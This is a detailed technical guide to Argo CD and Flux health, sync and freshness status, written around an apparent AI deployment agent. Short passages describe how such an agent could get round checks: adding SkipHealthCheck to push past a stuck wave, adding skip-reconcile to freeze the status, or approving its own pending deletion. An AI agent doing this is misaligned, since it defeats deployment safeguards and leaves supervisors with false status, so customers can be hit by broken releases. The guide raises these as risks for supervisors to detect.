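A faulty health script can affect the whole Application. According to *fix(health): treat nil return from Lua health status script as n/a* (snorwin, 2026), a Lua script that returned no value gave its object the status Unknown, the worst in the order. The proposed change would make Argo CD treat the missing value as meaning that no health status applies.

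### Working services that aren't Healthy

Argo CD can report an application as Progressing forever even though customers can use it. It counts an Ingress as Healthy only when the Ingress has an address in its status, but some Ingress controllers (the programs that carry out Ingress rules), including Contour and Traefik, may never write one. In Traefik, a configuration setting that publishes the address solves the problem.

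Akuity's *Argo CD Upgrade to v3.1.2 Causes OpenTelemetryCollector to Remain in Progressing State* describes a case in which the status stayed Progressing after an upgrade, although the application worked normally. OpenTelemetryCollector is a custom resource for a program that gathers monitoring data. Argo CD 3.1.2 had a new check that required a count of Pods in the resource's status, but the controller didn't provide the count in one mode of operation. Akuity, which sells a hosted version of Argo CD, suggested a temporary script that always returns Healthy. The script removes the false alarm, but it would also return Healthy if the collector failed.

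Restart policies cause a similar problem. Argo CD treats a Pod with the restart policy `Never` or `OnFailure` as a task that should finish, so it reports the Pod as Progressing while it runs. Some add-ons create Pods with these policies that are meant to run indefinitely. With the annotation `argocd.argoproj.io/ignore-restart-policy: "true"`, Argo CD assesses such a Pod like any other long-running Pod, and still reports it as Degraded if it fails. Argo CD ignores the annotation on hooks, because it would otherwise treat a hook as finished while it was still running.

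An agent that waits for Healthy in any of these cases will wait forever, so it needs a time limit. Nunn's example alert triggers after an Application has been Progressing for 10 minutes. According to Red Hat's *RFE*, a customer asked for a 15-minute limit on every sync to avoid correcting one health check after another. Reaching such a limit shows only that somebody should look at the individual objects.

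Degraded can also be misleading when an unrelated object in the same Application has failed. Argo CD has checked the health of CronJobs since version 3.2, and its upgrade guide *v3.1 to 3.2* warns that Applications may become Degraded after the upgrade as a result. Suppose checkout's Application includes a CronJob that emails a sales report every night, and last night's job failed. Even if the agent's rollout succeeded at 14:00, the Application would still be Degraded. If the agent assumed its own change was the cause, it might undo a good deployment.

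A CronJob's health status can also improve without any repair. When the next scheduled Job starts, the CronJob stops being Degraded until that Job ends, because the CronJob's own status field doesn't contain enough information about the previous Job while another is active. The upgrade guide lists the interim health status as Healthy, but the current health documentation lists it as Progressing. Either way, an agent that checks then won't see the failure, and if Jobs overlap constantly, it may never see it.

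Autoscalers have caused shorter false alarms. In *HorizontalPodAutoscaler causes degraded status*, the GitHub user lindlof (2021) complained of constant notifications whenever an autoscaler added Pods. Another user found that Argo CD marked the autoscaler as Degraded for 30 seconds to a minute after each new version. That user's deployment pipeline failed because it ran a command that waits for a Healthy status, and the command exited with an error when the autoscaler became Degraded. A third user thought this happened because the autoscaler didn't yet have enough measurements during a rollout.

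In all these cases, the health of each object is more informative than the Application's single status. Comparing each object's health before and after the change shows whether the email CronJob was already Degraded. Akuity's *Application Health Status in Argo CD and Resource-Level Messages* explains that Argo CD doesn't copy the objects' messages into the Application's health message. Since version 3.0, it also doesn't store each object's health in the Application object by default. An agent that reads only the Application object may therefore see Degraded without the cause, and must get the details from Argo CD's interface or from the individual objects.

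### What each health status establishes

The table applies to a whole Application under the rules of version 3.4 and later.

| Status | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Every existing object that counts passed its check. A Deployment that counts has all its requested Pods available and on its current template. | Whether an object is missing, whether objects without a check work, which commit is running, and whether customers' requests succeed |
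| Suspended | At least one object is paused, and no object that counts has a worse status. | Whether the paused object works, and when its pending changes will take effect |
| Progressing | At least one object hasn't passed its check, and none that counts is Degraded or Unknown. | Whether a rollout is slow or stuck, whether Pods failed after it finished, or whether the check itself is unsuitable |
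| Missing | None of the Application's objects exists, or a check explicitly returned Missing. | Whether a first sync never happened or somebody deleted the objects |
| Degraded | At least one check found a failure or an expired deadline. | Which object failed, whether the agent's change caused it, and whether customers are affected |
| Unknown | Argo CD couldn't assess at least one object. | Whether that object works |

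## Health and sync results that are out of date

Argo CD stores an Application's status and updates its parts at different times. Just after a sync, the operation phase can describe the new version of checkout while the health status still describes the old one.

### The first seconds after a sync

Suppose Argo CD applies the agent's commit, which changes checkout's image from 1.8.2 to 1.8.3. The sync has no hooks and applies everything in one step, so it finishes once Kubernetes has accepted the manifests. The times in this table are invented, but the order of events is typical.

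| Time | Event | Deployment's generation / observed generation | Operation phase | Application's health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00.0 | Argo CD writes the new image tag into the Deployment's spec. | 8 / 7 | Running | Healthy |
| 14:00:00.2 | Argo CD records that the sync has finished and queues a refresh. | 8 / 7 | Succeeded | Healthy |
| 14:00:00.5 | The Deployment's controller reads the new spec and creates a ReplicaSet. | 8 / 8 | Succeeded | Healthy |
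| 14:00:01.5 | Argo CD completes the refresh and finds too few Pods of the new version. | 8 / 8 | Succeeded | Progressing |
| 14:02:00 | All 6 Pods run 1.8.3 and are available. | 8 / 8 | Succeeded | Healthy |

For 1.3 seconds, the Application is both Succeeded and Healthy although no Pod runs 1.8.3. Succeeded refers to the new commit, and Healthy is left over from the comparison before the sync. An agent that checks the two fields at 14:00:01 reads the same values as at 14:02:00. This period can last longer if many other Applications are waiting for a refresh.

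The sync status also comes from the earlier comparison, because Argo CD stores sync status and health together at the end of a comparison. It stays OutOfSync until the refresh at 14:00:01.5, so in this timeline an agent that also required Synced at its own commit would have rejected the early result.

### What comparing generations can settle

When Argo CD checks a Deployment's health, it compares the generation with the observed generation. If it checked checkout's Deployment at 14:00:00.2, it would find generation 8 and observed generation 7, and return Progressing. This comparison stops a new check from returning Healthy based on the old generation's status, but the Application's health isn't corrected until Argo CD runs that check. An agent can avoid the wait by reading both numbers from the Deployment itself.

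Even when the observed generation matches the spec's generation, some of the status may still be old. In *Deployment rollout status not reliable when using status.conditions*, the GitHub user sicavz (2024) described a program that waited for rollouts to finish. After a Deployment's rollout timed out, the program changed the image. In two log entries 4 milliseconds apart, the observed generation rose from 1 to 2, matching the new spec, but the conditions didn't change. They still included ProgressDeadlineExceeded from the previous rollout, so the program reported that the new rollout had failed before it had started.

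Another user could reproduce this only if a ReplicaSet with the new image already existed, as it does when somebody rolls back to an earlier version. An agent could run into the same situation if it deployed the mistyped tag 1.8.33 and then went back to 1.8.2. Argo CD's check looks for ProgressDeadlineExceeded before it counts Pods, so it could briefly report Degraded after the correction. An agent that took this to mean the correction had failed might undo it.

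In the log that sicavz published, the count of updated Pods changed along with the observed generation, so the counts were current even though the conditions were not. A script that required all the new Pods to be available would not have reported success too early.

Custom resources may have no observed generation. OperatorPolicy, a resource in Red Hat's multi-cluster management product, Advanced Cluster Management, once lacked one. An OperatorPolicy specifies an add-on that a cluster should have, and its status contains a message on whether the cluster complies. Argo CD could not determine whether that message referred to the latest spec. Red Hat's *Add status.observedGeneration to OperatorPolicy* added the field so that a health check could return Progressing while the observed generation differed from the current one. A related resource, ConfigurationPolicy, already recorded this number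 as `lastEvaluatedGeneration`.

A health check also has to use the field, and the Lua script for certificates in the previous section ignores it. If the agent adds a domain name to checkout's certificate, the Ready condition may still refer to the certificate without the new name. The script would return Healthy, then Degraded once cert-manager sets the condition to False, then Healthy again when the new certificate is ready. Argo CD's advice on custom checks warns of this flapping.

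### A "deployed" message before the deployment

Argo CD can send a message to a chat channel or another program when an Application meets a condition, called a trigger. A Red Hat customer used the standard `on-deployed` trigger to notify another system of each successful deployment. Often, though not every time, the message arrived while the Application was still Progressing. The case is GITOPS-3699 in Red Hat's issue tracker, under the title Red Hat's *Argocd notification-controller sends "success" notification when application is stilll in "progressing" state*, and it corresponds to issue 9070 in Argo CD's own tracker. The trigger had this condition:

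```yaml
when: app.status.operationState.phase in ['Succeeded'] and app.status.health.status == 'Healthy'
```

These two fields conflict in the timeline above. The condition doesn't test the sync status, the generation or the age of the health result.

The trigger was also set to send only one message per operation revision. This prevents repeated messages when health alternates between Healthy and Progressing, but if the message is sent too early, no second one follows for that commit when the rollout finishes. If the early message starts a set of tests, they may run against the old version and pass.

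The customer suspected a race condition and required at least ten seconds to pass after the sync began before a message could be sent. The false messages stopped, but the customer ran large numbers of deployments in parallel and complained that the wait slowed them down. The delay also counts from the start of the sync, so if a sync takes twelve seconds, the ten seconds are already over when the phase becomes Succeeded, and the old Healthy status can trigger the message immediately.

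According to Red Hat's *Timestamp for Application Health Status*, Argo CD originally didn't record when an Application's health last changed, so nobody could tell how long it had been the same. The developers added the field `status.health.lastTransitionTime` to record this time. Red Hat reports that the `on-deployed` trigger now uses this field to prevent false messages.

The `on-deployed` example in Argo CD's *Triggers* still tests only for Succeeded and Healthy, so an administrator who copies it also copies the race condition. The trigger installed in a particular cluster may differ, and a supervisor can read it in the `argocd-notifications-cm` ConfigMap.

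Unlike the customer's trigger, the documented example sends one message per sync revision, so a commit that changes only a README file can produce another success message without a deployment. When several Applications share a repository, Argo CD recommends sending one message per operation revision instead.

Checking the timestamp doesn't work in every case either. If the agent changes only the connection pool size in checkout's ConfigMap, no rollout starts and the Application stays Healthy. The last health change might then be days older than the sync, and a trigger that required a health change after the sync would never send its message. It is better to wait a set period after the end of the sync or the last health change, whichever is later.

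### A successful deployment declared a failure

An old result can also make a successful change look like a failure. Red Hat's *Argo CD status.operationState.syncResult[] reports stale resources after prune*, numbered ACM-27917, describes automation that rebuilt small clusters, each consisting of a single machine. Every cluster had a manifest of the kind ClusterInstance, and one Argo CD Application covered them all. The failure occurred repeatedly when somebody removed and restored two clusters, A and B, in parallel:

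1. Somebody removed the manifests for A and B from Git, and Argo CD deleted the two ClusterInstances.
2. Somebody restored A's manifest in a new commit.
3. The automation waited for A to appear in the list of objects that Argo CD stores with the result of a sync.
4. The list continued to show only the deleted ClusterInstance for B. The automation ran out of time and marked the deployment as failed.
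5. Somebody later restored B's manifest, and the list finally changed.

A's ClusterInstance had existed since step 2. Audit logs confirmed this, and its creation time matched Argo CD's sync of the commit. The person who filed the report suspected that Argo CD had kept old data after a deletion left the Application with no objects, or that deleting and recreating objects in quick succession had caused a race condition.

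Red Hat closed the report as "Not a Bug" without giving a reason in the ticket. It may regard the list as a record of a single operation, not an inventory of what exists. If so, the automation's test would be unsuitable, but that wouldn't explain why A was missing if the sync of A's commit did create it.

The automation could have avoided the error by checking the cluster for A's ClusterInstance. The list is still useful for seeing what a sync did to each object, as long as the revision stored with it is the expected one. This condition also applies when Argo CD sends the list to another program, a setup that Argo CD's *Examples* explains.

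### Health of individual objects since version 3.0

Before version 3.0, Argo CD stored each resource's health status in the Application object, in the field `status.resources[].health`. Every change to one of these statuses required another update to the Application, which put load on Argo CD's controller, so Argo CD moved them to separate storage in 3.0. The Application object still contains the health status of the Application as a whole, including when that health status last changed.

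Scripts that read the old field can now return wrong results without an error. For example, a supervisor's script that counts how often the word Degraded appears in the field will find no matches after the upgrade, even if checkout's Deployment has failed. A script that waits for every object in the list to be Healthy will never finish, even if they all are.

The upgrade guide tells users to get these statuses from Argo CD's API or from `argocd app get` with JSON output. The command `argocd app list` no longer returns them. A script can check where the statuses are stored by reading `status.resourceHealthSource`, which is `appTree` if they are stored outside the Application and blank if they are still in it.

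Administrators can restore the old behaviour by setting `controller.resource.health.persist` to true. Red Hat made this the default in version 1.17 of OpenShift GitOps, its packaged edition of Argo CD. According to Red Hat's *Health status in the Application CR*, another of its products needed the field to display the health of objects. A script that reads the field may therefore work with Red Hat's edition but find nothing in a standard installation of Argo CD 3.0.

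### When Argo CD stops updating the status

The annotation `argocd.argoproj.io/skip-reconcile: "true"` makes Argo CD stop reconciling an Application. If somebody adds it to an Application that is Synced and Healthy, both statuses can stay unchanged indefinitely, whatever happens in the cluster. An agent that can edit the Application can add the annotation, so a supervisor should check for it.

The annotation also has ordinary uses. In one arrangement for managing many clusters, a central cluster holds a copy of each Application, and Argo CD in the destination cluster deploys it. The central copy has the annotation, and a separate controller is supposed to fill in its status. Red Hat's *ACM shows ArgoCD Applications in constant "Refreshing" state when using pull-model integration* describes a fault in which that controller didn't do so, and the central copies stayed at "Refreshing" although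 the Applications had deployed correctly and were healthy. In such a case, the status in the destination cluster is the one to read.

An Application's status can also be out of date because the controller that compares and syncs Applications has stopped. The Application is an object stored in Kubernetes, so its last status remains readable, and nothing marks it as expired. Requesting a refresh is a simple test because it adds an annotation that the controller removes when the refresh is complete. If the annotation is still there several minutes later, the status hasn't been recomputed since the request. Heavy load can have a similar effect. Intel's *Argo CD Issues* mentions rare cases in which Applications on an overloaded Argo CD stayed out of sync even after a hard refresh and a manual sync.

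Argo CD may also lose its connection to the cluster where checkout runs. It keeps a copy of that cluster's objects in memory and updates the copy from a stream of changes. If the stream breaks, Argo CD can keep comparing Git with the old copy until it detects the fault.

The information can also be old before it reaches Argo CD. If the Deployment's controller stops, an edit raises the Deployment's generation but not its observed generation. Existing monitoring may already detect this, since Prometheus Operator's *Kube Deployment Generation Mismatch* documents a standard alert for it. If a machine loses its network connection, its kubelet can't report on its Pods. By default, Kubernetes waits a little under a minute before it marks those Pods as not ready.

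An old timestamp on its own is weak evidence that a status is out of date. A stable service's health may have last changed months ago. Argo CD also skips a refresh when an object's health stays the same and only ignored fields change. Requesting a refresh and checking that it has finished is a more direct test.

### A freshness test

A check that waits for Progressing and then Healthy, to exclude the old result, may never finish, because Argo CD may not record Progressing at all, for example when the edit starts no rollout. Red Hat's *Argo CD Progressive Sync/Rollout ApplicationSet status stuck in Pending* describes a related fault in progressive syncs, in which Argo CD updates a set of Applications in steps. Statuses relayed from another cluster could jump straight from OutOfSync to Synced. The controller running the steps was waiting for Progressing, so it kept listing finished Applications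 as Pending.

The following test doesn't depend on seeing an intermediate status. `edit_present` checks whether the agent's edit is still in the files at a given commit, as Octopus does.

```text
quiet_period = 60 seconds
time_limit   = 15 minutes
good_since   = none

request a refresh of the Application

every 5 seconds until time_limit:
    app        = read the Application
    deployment = read the Deployment from its own cluster

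    current =
        the refresh has finished
        and app.sync_status == Synced
        and edit_present(app.sync_revision)
        and app.operation_phase == Succeeded
        and edit_present(app.operation_revision)
        and deployment.observed_generation == deployment.generation
        and app.health == Healthy

    if not current:
        good_since = none
    else:
        if good_since is none:
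            good_since = now
        last_change = latest of (good_since,
                                 app.operation_finished_at,
                                 app.health_last_changed_at)
        if now - last_change >= quiet_period:
            return "current and stable"

return "not established"
```

The test checks the edit at two revisions because Argo CD can compare a commit without applying it. In the earlier example, where an ignore rule hid a replica count, the operation revision would still be the previous commit, so the test would not pass.

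If the commit changes several objects, the generation check should cover each one that has an observed generation. A ConfigMap has none, so the agent has to compare its live contents with the intended contents.

The timestamps reveal changes between readings. If checkout became Progressing for two seconds and then Healthy again, readings five seconds apart might miss it, but the updated time of the last health change would restart the quiet period. A quiet period of sixty seconds also gives the readiness probe time to detect a fault that appears just after the rollout. A team with many parallel deployments might choose a shorter period and accept more risk of a premature result.

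A result of "not established" shouldn't trigger an automatic rollback. The automation in ACM-27917 treated a timeout as proof of failure, although the object it was waiting for already existed. An agent that times out should report which line of the test didn't hold, so that somebody can check the object concerned.

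## Argo CD syncs that stop part-way

Argo CD can apply a commit in several steps and wait for each step to finish before it starts the next. If a step fails or never finishes, only some of the agent's changes are live.

### The order of a sync

Argo CD begins a sync with a dry run of the manifests. If any manifest fails, Argo CD stops before making any changes, except possibly creating the application's namespace. According to a comment in Argo CD's source code, the dry run catches errors such as bad syntax but not edits to immutable fields, which can't be changed after the object is created. A Job's Pod template is immutable, so a commit that edits an existing Job's template can pass the dry run and then fail partway through the sync.

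Argo CD then sorts the objects by phase, wave, kind and finally name, according to Argo CD's *Sync Phases and Waves*. Ordinary manifests belong to the Sync phase. The other phases contain only hooks, which are objects (usually Jobs) that an annotation assigns to a phase.

| Phase | When its hooks run | If a hook fails |
|---|---|---|
| PreSync | Before Argo CD applies the ordinary manifests | The sync fails, and the ordinary manifests stay unapplied |
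| Sync | Together with the ordinary manifests | The sync fails, possibly with some manifests already applied |
| PostSync | After the ordinary objects have become healthy | The sync fails, although the new version is already live |
| SyncFail | After the sync has failed | Argo CD marks the operation as failed and does nothing more |

Within a phase, Argo CD goes through the waves from lowest number to highest. An annotation sets an object's wave, which is 0 by default and can be negative. Within a wave, namespaces come first, then other built-in kinds, then custom resources.

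Argo CD applies the lowest-numbered wave that contains an out-of-sync or unhealthy object, then repeats this until every wave is in sync and healthy. An object that the agent never touched can therefore block the agent's change. If an object in wave 0 has been broken since last week, Argo CD won't apply a new image in wave 1 until someone repairs that object.

In a sync with several steps, Argo CD continues past an object that is Healthy and fails the sync if one is Degraded. It waits while an object is Progressing or Suspended, so a paused Deployment can hold up a sync indefinitely. Objects without a health check, such as ConfigMaps, pass as soon as Argo CD has applied them.

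Argo CD also pauses for two seconds between waves by default. This gives other controllers time to react to the new spec, so Argo CD is less likely to read an old Healthy status and start the next wave too early. Administrators can change the delay with the environment variable `ARGOCD_SYNC_WAVE_DELAY`. Two seconds may be too short for a slow controller, especially if its objects have no observed generation to show that a status is old.

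### A release that stops in wave 1

Suppose the agent's next task is to release version 1.9.0 of checkout, with a new public address for express payments. The new version expects a database column named `total`, which is called `amount` in the current database. The agent's commit has three waves:

- **Wave 0** contains a Job that renames the column.
- **Wave 1** contains checkout's Deployment, with the image changed from 1.8.3 to 1.9.0.
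- **Wave 2** contains an Ingress that routes the new address to checkout.

The agent forgets a setting that version 1.9.0 needs at startup, so every new Pod crashes. The sync starts at 14:00:00, and the Job finishes 30 seconds later. Argo CD then writes the new image into the Deployment's spec and waits for the Deployment to become healthy. At 14:05, the cluster is in this state:

| Object | What is live | Object's sync status | Object's health |
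|---|---|---|---|
| Migration Job | The Job has finished, and the column is now `total` | Synced | Healthy |
| Deployment | The spec names 1.9.0. Three new Pods are crashing, and five old Pods run 1.8.3 | Synced | Progressing |
| Ingress | Nothing, because Argo CD hasn't reached wave 2 | OutOfSync | Missing |

The five old Pods still query the column `amount`, which has been renamed, so customers' payments fail. If the readiness probe tests only whether the process responds, the Pods stay ready and keep receiving traffic. Neither the old configuration nor the new one, applied in full, would have combined version 1.8.3 with the renamed column.

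The Application's own fields change once the Deployment passes its 600-second progress deadline, at about 14:10:30. The Deployment becomes Degraded, which makes the first sync attempt fail, and Argo CD then retries.

| Field | 14:05 | 14:12 | 14:15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sync status | OutOfSync | OutOfSync | OutOfSync |
| Operation phase | Running | Running | Failed |
| Operation revision | The agent's commit | The agent's commit | The agent's commit |
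| Application's health, version 3.4 or later | Progressing | Degraded | Degraded |

At 14:05, the operation's message is "waiting for healthy state of apps/Deployment/checkout", which identifies the object holding up the sync. The failure message shows only that one or more tasks "completed unsuccessfully", because Argo CD adds a reason only for objects it couldn't apply, and Kubernetes accepted this Deployment. An agent that starts from the failure message has to look through the results for individual objects to find the cause.

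A sync can also stop within a wave. If Kubernetes rejects one object, Argo CD still tries to apply the others in the same wave before the sync fails. For example, if checkout's ConfigMap and Deployment are both in wave 1 and a cluster policy rejects the ConfigMap, the new image would start with the old settings. The operation phase would be Failed even though a rollout was under way.

### Rollback and retries

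Argo CD doesn't undo the waves it has applied. After a failure, it runs any SyncFail hooks and records the result. A SyncFail hook could reverse the changes, but somebody has to write the script. Argo CD offers a manual rollback to an earlier deployment, but not for an Application with automated sync on, according to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*.

With automated sync, the usual way to undo a change is to revert its commit in Git. Argo CD would then set the Deployment back to 1.8.3, but the database column would still be called `total`. Deleting the migration Job wouldn't undo the migration either. Payments would resume only after another migration renamed the column, or after a corrected version 1.9.0 started.

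In the documentation's example retry policy, Argo CD waits 5 seconds before the first retry and then doubles the wait each time, up to a maximum of 3 minutes per wait. The waits before five retries are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 seconds, which total 155 seconds. In the checkout example, each retry fails within seconds because the Deployment is already Degraded, so the operation fails permanently at about 14:13:30.

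Automated sync then stops retrying the commit. This makes sense when the mistake is in the commit, but the cause of the failure may be outside Git. Red Hat's *If the first sync attempt has failed, selfHeal has no effect* describes an Application that stayed stuck on a permissions error even though self-heal was on and the retry limit was 20. An administrator who grants a missing permission after the last retry may still have to start a sync by hand.

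Red Hat's *Application operation from progressive sync do not have retries by default* reports that in version 2.12.4, Applications in a progressive sync weren't retried at all after an error unless somebody had configured retries.

A commit that fixes the problem may also have to wait for the failing sync to end. A customer complained to Red Hat that Argo CD kept working on the previous version after someone had pushed a new one. If the agent pushed a fix for the missing setting at 14:03, Argo CD might not apply it for another ten minutes.

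`retry.refresh` lets Argo CD pick up a new commit when it retries, which here would be just after 14:10:30. It doesn't shorten the first attempt, so somebody has to terminate the running operation to apply the fix sooner. A StatefulSet has no progress deadline, so its first attempt might never end on its own.

### When a successful hook proves little

Many teams run database migrations as PreSync hooks instead of ordinary Jobs. Argo CD determines whether such a hook succeeded only from the hook object. If a Job's process exits with code 0, the phase passes and the sync continues, whatever state the database is in.

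Argo CD's example of a migration hook uses psql, PostgreSQL's command-line client, to run a file of SQL statements. By default, psql continues after a failed statement and still exits with code 0. If the statement that renames checkout's column failed, the Job would succeed and Argo CD would deploy a version that expects a column that doesn't exist. Setting psql's `ON_ERROR_STOP` variable makes it stop at the first error and exit with a nonzero code.

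Even a correct exit code shows only whether the script succeeded. For stronger evidence, Argo CD recommends a custom resource whose controller tracks the database's state, with a health check that reads the controller's status. The next sync wave then waits until the database reaches the intended state.

PreSync hooks can also run with old settings, because Argo CD runs them before it applies the Application's ordinary ConfigMaps and Secrets. If one commit changes the database password in a Secret and adds a migration that reads it, the migration gets the old password. On a first deployment, the Secret may not exist yet. The documentation suggests keeping the hook's credentials outside the Application or making the Secret a PreSync hook in an earlier wave.

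#### Hooks that don't run

Argo CD can sync selected objects instead of the whole Application, but hooks don't run in these selective syncs. If an agent syncs only checkout's Deployment, Argo CD skips both the PreSync migration and any test set up as a PostSync hook.

After a selective sync, which skips hooks, the operation phase can still be Succeeded. The Application can also be Synced at the agent's commit, since hooks don't count towards the sync status. But a selective sync adds no entry to the Application's history, so a supervisor can detect it by checking for a missing entry.

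The similarly named option `ApplyOutOfSyncOnly=true` also makes Argo CD apply fewer objects, but Argo CD still runs the hooks and records the sync in its history.

#### Hooks that run more than once

Hooks run in every full sync, even if nothing relevant to them has changed. A manual sync, a self-heal or an edit to an unrelated object will start the migration again. Most migration tools record which changes they have made and skip them on the next run, but a handwritten script may not. For example, a script that credits each customer's account with 10 euros would do so again at the next self-heal.

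Rerunning hooks on a retry can also hide the original fault. Suppose the column rename in the checkout example were a PreSync hook with strict error handling. The first attempt would rename the column and then fail because the new Pods crashed. On the first retry, the hook would exit with an error because `amount` no longer existed. An agent reading the final result would see a failed migration and might try to repair a database change that had worked, when the real problem was the missing setting.

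#### Hooks that outlast the sync, or disappear too soon

A sync stays open while a hook runs. If a long migration exceeds the operation's time limit, or somebody terminates the operation, Argo CD deletes the hook object and marks the sync as failed. Work the hook started elsewhere can continue. A database might still be building an index after the Job that requested it has been deleted, so an agent shouldn't restart the migration until it has checked the database.

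A sync may also wait for a hook that no longer exists if Kubernetes deletes a finished Job before Argo CD has read its result. The Job's `ttlSecondsAfterFinished` setting can cause this, and Argo CD's documentation recommends using Argo CD's own deletion policies instead. The default policy keeps a finished hook in the cluster until just before its next run, which also gives a supervisor time to read its logs. The `HookSucceeded` policy deletes the hook after it succeeds, which may also remove the evidence of what its script did.

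A related fault affected some upgrades of the ingress-nginx controller under Argo CD 2.x. The sync operation stayed at Running, waiting for a hook Job that was "Pending deletion". The documented workaround gives the Job the hook type `Skip`, so Argo CD never applies it. The sync then succeeds, but this doesn't show that the Job's work was done.

### When Argo CD starts the next wave too early

If the last wave contains no hooks and nothing comes after it, Argo CD marks the operation as Succeeded once Kubernetes has accepted the wave's objects, without waiting for them to become healthy. If checkout's new Pods had started properly, the sync would have succeeded as soon as the Ingress existed, even if the Ingress never received an address. If there is a PostSync hook, Argo CD waits for the Ingress to become healthy before running it.

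Some teams manage several Applications through a parent Application, whose manifests are themselves Applications. Suppose a parent has one child for the database in wave 0 and another for checkout in wave 1. Since version 1.8, Argo CD has had no default health check for Applications, so it can move on to wave 1 as soon as the database's Application object exists. It can create checkout's Application seconds later, while the database is still being installed, and report the parent's sync as Succeeded.

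An administrator can restore the health check, but Argo CD may still read the child's status too early. In the GitHub discussion *Sync waves skipping & Application controller performance*, a user with four child Applications found that Argo CD sometimes skipped waves, more often after an upgrade to version 2.12. Raising the delay between waves from the default to 10 seconds didn't help, but 30 seconds did. Argo CD probably skipped waves because the children still showed Healthy from their previous deployment when it checked them. A longer delay makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, and with four waves, 30 seconds between each adds a minute and a half to every sync.

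People can also set the annotation `argocd.argoproj.io/sync-options: SkipHealthCheck=true` on an object. Argo CD then counts the object as synced as soon as it has applied it, and later waves don't wait for it to become healthy. This is useful for an object that works but never passes its health check.

The option probably arrived in Argo CD 3.5, since the feature list in Argo CD's *v3.4.0 rc1* doesn't include it. Version 3.5 had a release candidate in June 2026, according to InfoQ's *Argo CD 3.5 Tightens Supply Chain Security with Internal mTLS* (2026). If an agent is working with an older installation, the annotation may have no effect.

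Where the annotation does work, an agent may be tempted to use it to get past a stuck wave. On checkout's Deployment, it would let Argo CD go on to wave 2, open the express payment address while the new Pods were crashing, and mark the operation Succeeded. A supervisor who finds this annotation in a commit should ask why the object can't become healthy.

### Deletions during a sync

When Argo CD prunes objects that are no longer in Git, it follows the waves in reverse. If a commit removes the migration Job, the Deployment and the Ingress from the checkout example, Argo CD deletes the Ingress first, then the Deployment, then the Job. If it can't delete the Deployment, it marks the operation as failed and leaves the Job in place.

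Argo CD also used to request a deletion and go on to the next wave without waiting for the object's clean-up steps to finish, as Red Hat's ticket *Sync-waves not working as expected* (GITOPS-2642) describes. Red Hat has resolved the ticket. Argo CD now waits for the deletion to finish, so a stuck clean-up step can keep the whole sync at Running.

A sync also stays open if an object has the option `Prune=confirm` and nobody has approved its deletion. Approval can be an annotation on the Application, so an agent with write access to the Application could itself approve the deletion.

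Within a single wave, Argo CD deletes old objects before it creates new ones. This is risky when an agent renames an object, since Argo CD treats the new name as a different object. If the agent renamed checkout's Deployment and pruning were on, Argo CD would request deletion of the old Deployment and then create the new one. If the new Pods crashed, checkout might have no working Pods. `PruneLast=true` postpones deletions until everything else in the sync is healthy, so the old Deployment would remain if the new Pods crashed.

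A sync can also hang if somebody deletes an object by hand while Argo CD is waiting for it, because a deleted object can never become healthy. Red Hat's ticket *Argo CD: Health check loop doesn't detect resource deletion during sync operation* (GITOPS-8885) describes this happening in a sync with waves. The ticket is marked as unresolved, but the changelog of Argo CD's first 3.4 release candidate lists a fix. With the fix, the sync fails if the object no longer exists, with a message that the object is missing and might have been deleted. On an older version, somebody has to notice the hang and terminate the operation.

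Deleting a whole Application can also stop part-way, because deletion has its own hooks. If a PreDelete hook fails, Argo CD keeps all the Application's objects, and checkout continues to run. If a PostDelete hook fails, Argo CD has already deleted the objects, but the Application itself remains. Both cases leave an Application with a `DeletionError` condition, so an agent has to check the cluster to find out whether the Deployment and the other objects still exist.

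## What Flux means by Ready

Each Flux object has one main condition, Ready, instead of separate sync and health statuses. The object's configuration determines what Ready covers. By default, it means that Flux applied the manifests, whether or not any workload started. If the configuration includes health checks, it means that the checks passed within a time limit.

### From a commit to Ready

For checkout, Flux needs two objects in the cluster. A GitRepository names the repository and branch to fetch, and a Kustomization names the folder to apply. (Kustomize also reads a file called a kustomization, which is something else.) Flux's *Kustomization* describes how a new commit passes through them:

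1. Flux fetches the branch at a set interval and stores the files as an artifact, labelled with the commit. The GitRepository is then Ready, with the message "stored artifact for revision" and the commit.
2. The new artifact triggers the Kustomization. Flux sets its Reconciling condition to True and its Ready condition to Unknown.
3. Flux builds the manifests, validates them against the Kubernetes API and applies them.
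4. If pruning is on, Flux requests the deletion of objects that are no longer in Git, without waiting for them to disappear.
5. Flux runs the health checks, if there are any.
6. Flux sets the Kustomization's Ready condition to True, with the message "Applied revision" and the commit.

Both objects have a Ready condition, so an agent has to read the right one. A Ready GitRepository shows only that Flux fetched the commit.

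Flux doesn't run the health checks in step 5 by default. In the documentation's first example, which has no health checks, Flux creates a Deployment, a Service and an autoscaler and completes the reconciliation in 176 milliseconds. Flux then marks the Kustomization Ready, though Kubernetes could hardly have downloaded an image and started a Pod in that time.

With `wait: true`, Flux checks every object that the Kustomization applies and ignores any `healthChecks` list. Without it, Flux checks only the objects on that list. The `timeout` field sets the time limit for the checks and defaults to the Kustomization's interval, according to Flux's *Kustomize API reference v1*.

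Suppose the agent again mistypes checkout's image tag as 1.8.33. The times in this table are invented.

| Time | Event | Ready without health checks | Ready with `wait` and a 3-minute timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The agent pushes its commit | True, previous commit | True, previous commit |
| 14:00:30 | Flux fetches the commit and starts to apply it | Unknown | Unknown |
| 14:00:31 | Flux has applied the manifests, and the new Pods can't download their image | True, agent's commit | Unknown |
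| 14:03:31 | The time limit expires | True, agent's commit | False, with the reason HealthCheckFailed |

The three-minute limit comes from the production settings suggested in Flux's documentation. It exposes the mistake sooner than Argo CD's health status, which stays Progressing for ten minutes. But if a normal rollout of checkout took four minutes, Ready would become False even though nothing was wrong. Under the suggested settings, Flux would try again after two minutes and set Ready to True if the Deployment had become healthy. Flux keeps retrying until it succeeds, whereas Argo CD's automated sync stops trying to apply a commit after a fixed number of retries.

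A long timeout can also delay a fix. Users often complained that after somebody pushed a fix for a broken deployment, Flux waited for the full timeout before acting on it (Flux, 2026). Since version 2.8, administrators can let a new revision cancel the running health checks.

Flux checks health only during a reconciliation. The suggested settings include a 60-minute interval, so if checkout's Pods start crashing ten minutes after a successful check, the Kustomization can stay Ready for another 50 minutes. Argo CD refreshes an Application when its objects change, so it would usually detect the crashes within seconds.

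### How kstatus decides that an object is ready

Flux computes health with kstatus, a library that began in the Kubernetes project. In 2023, the original was months behind new Kubernetes releases, so Flux made its own version, which Helm now also uses. The library gives each object one of six statuses: InProgress, Failed, Current, Terminating, NotFound or Unknown. Flux waits for Current, which means that the live state matches the desired state.

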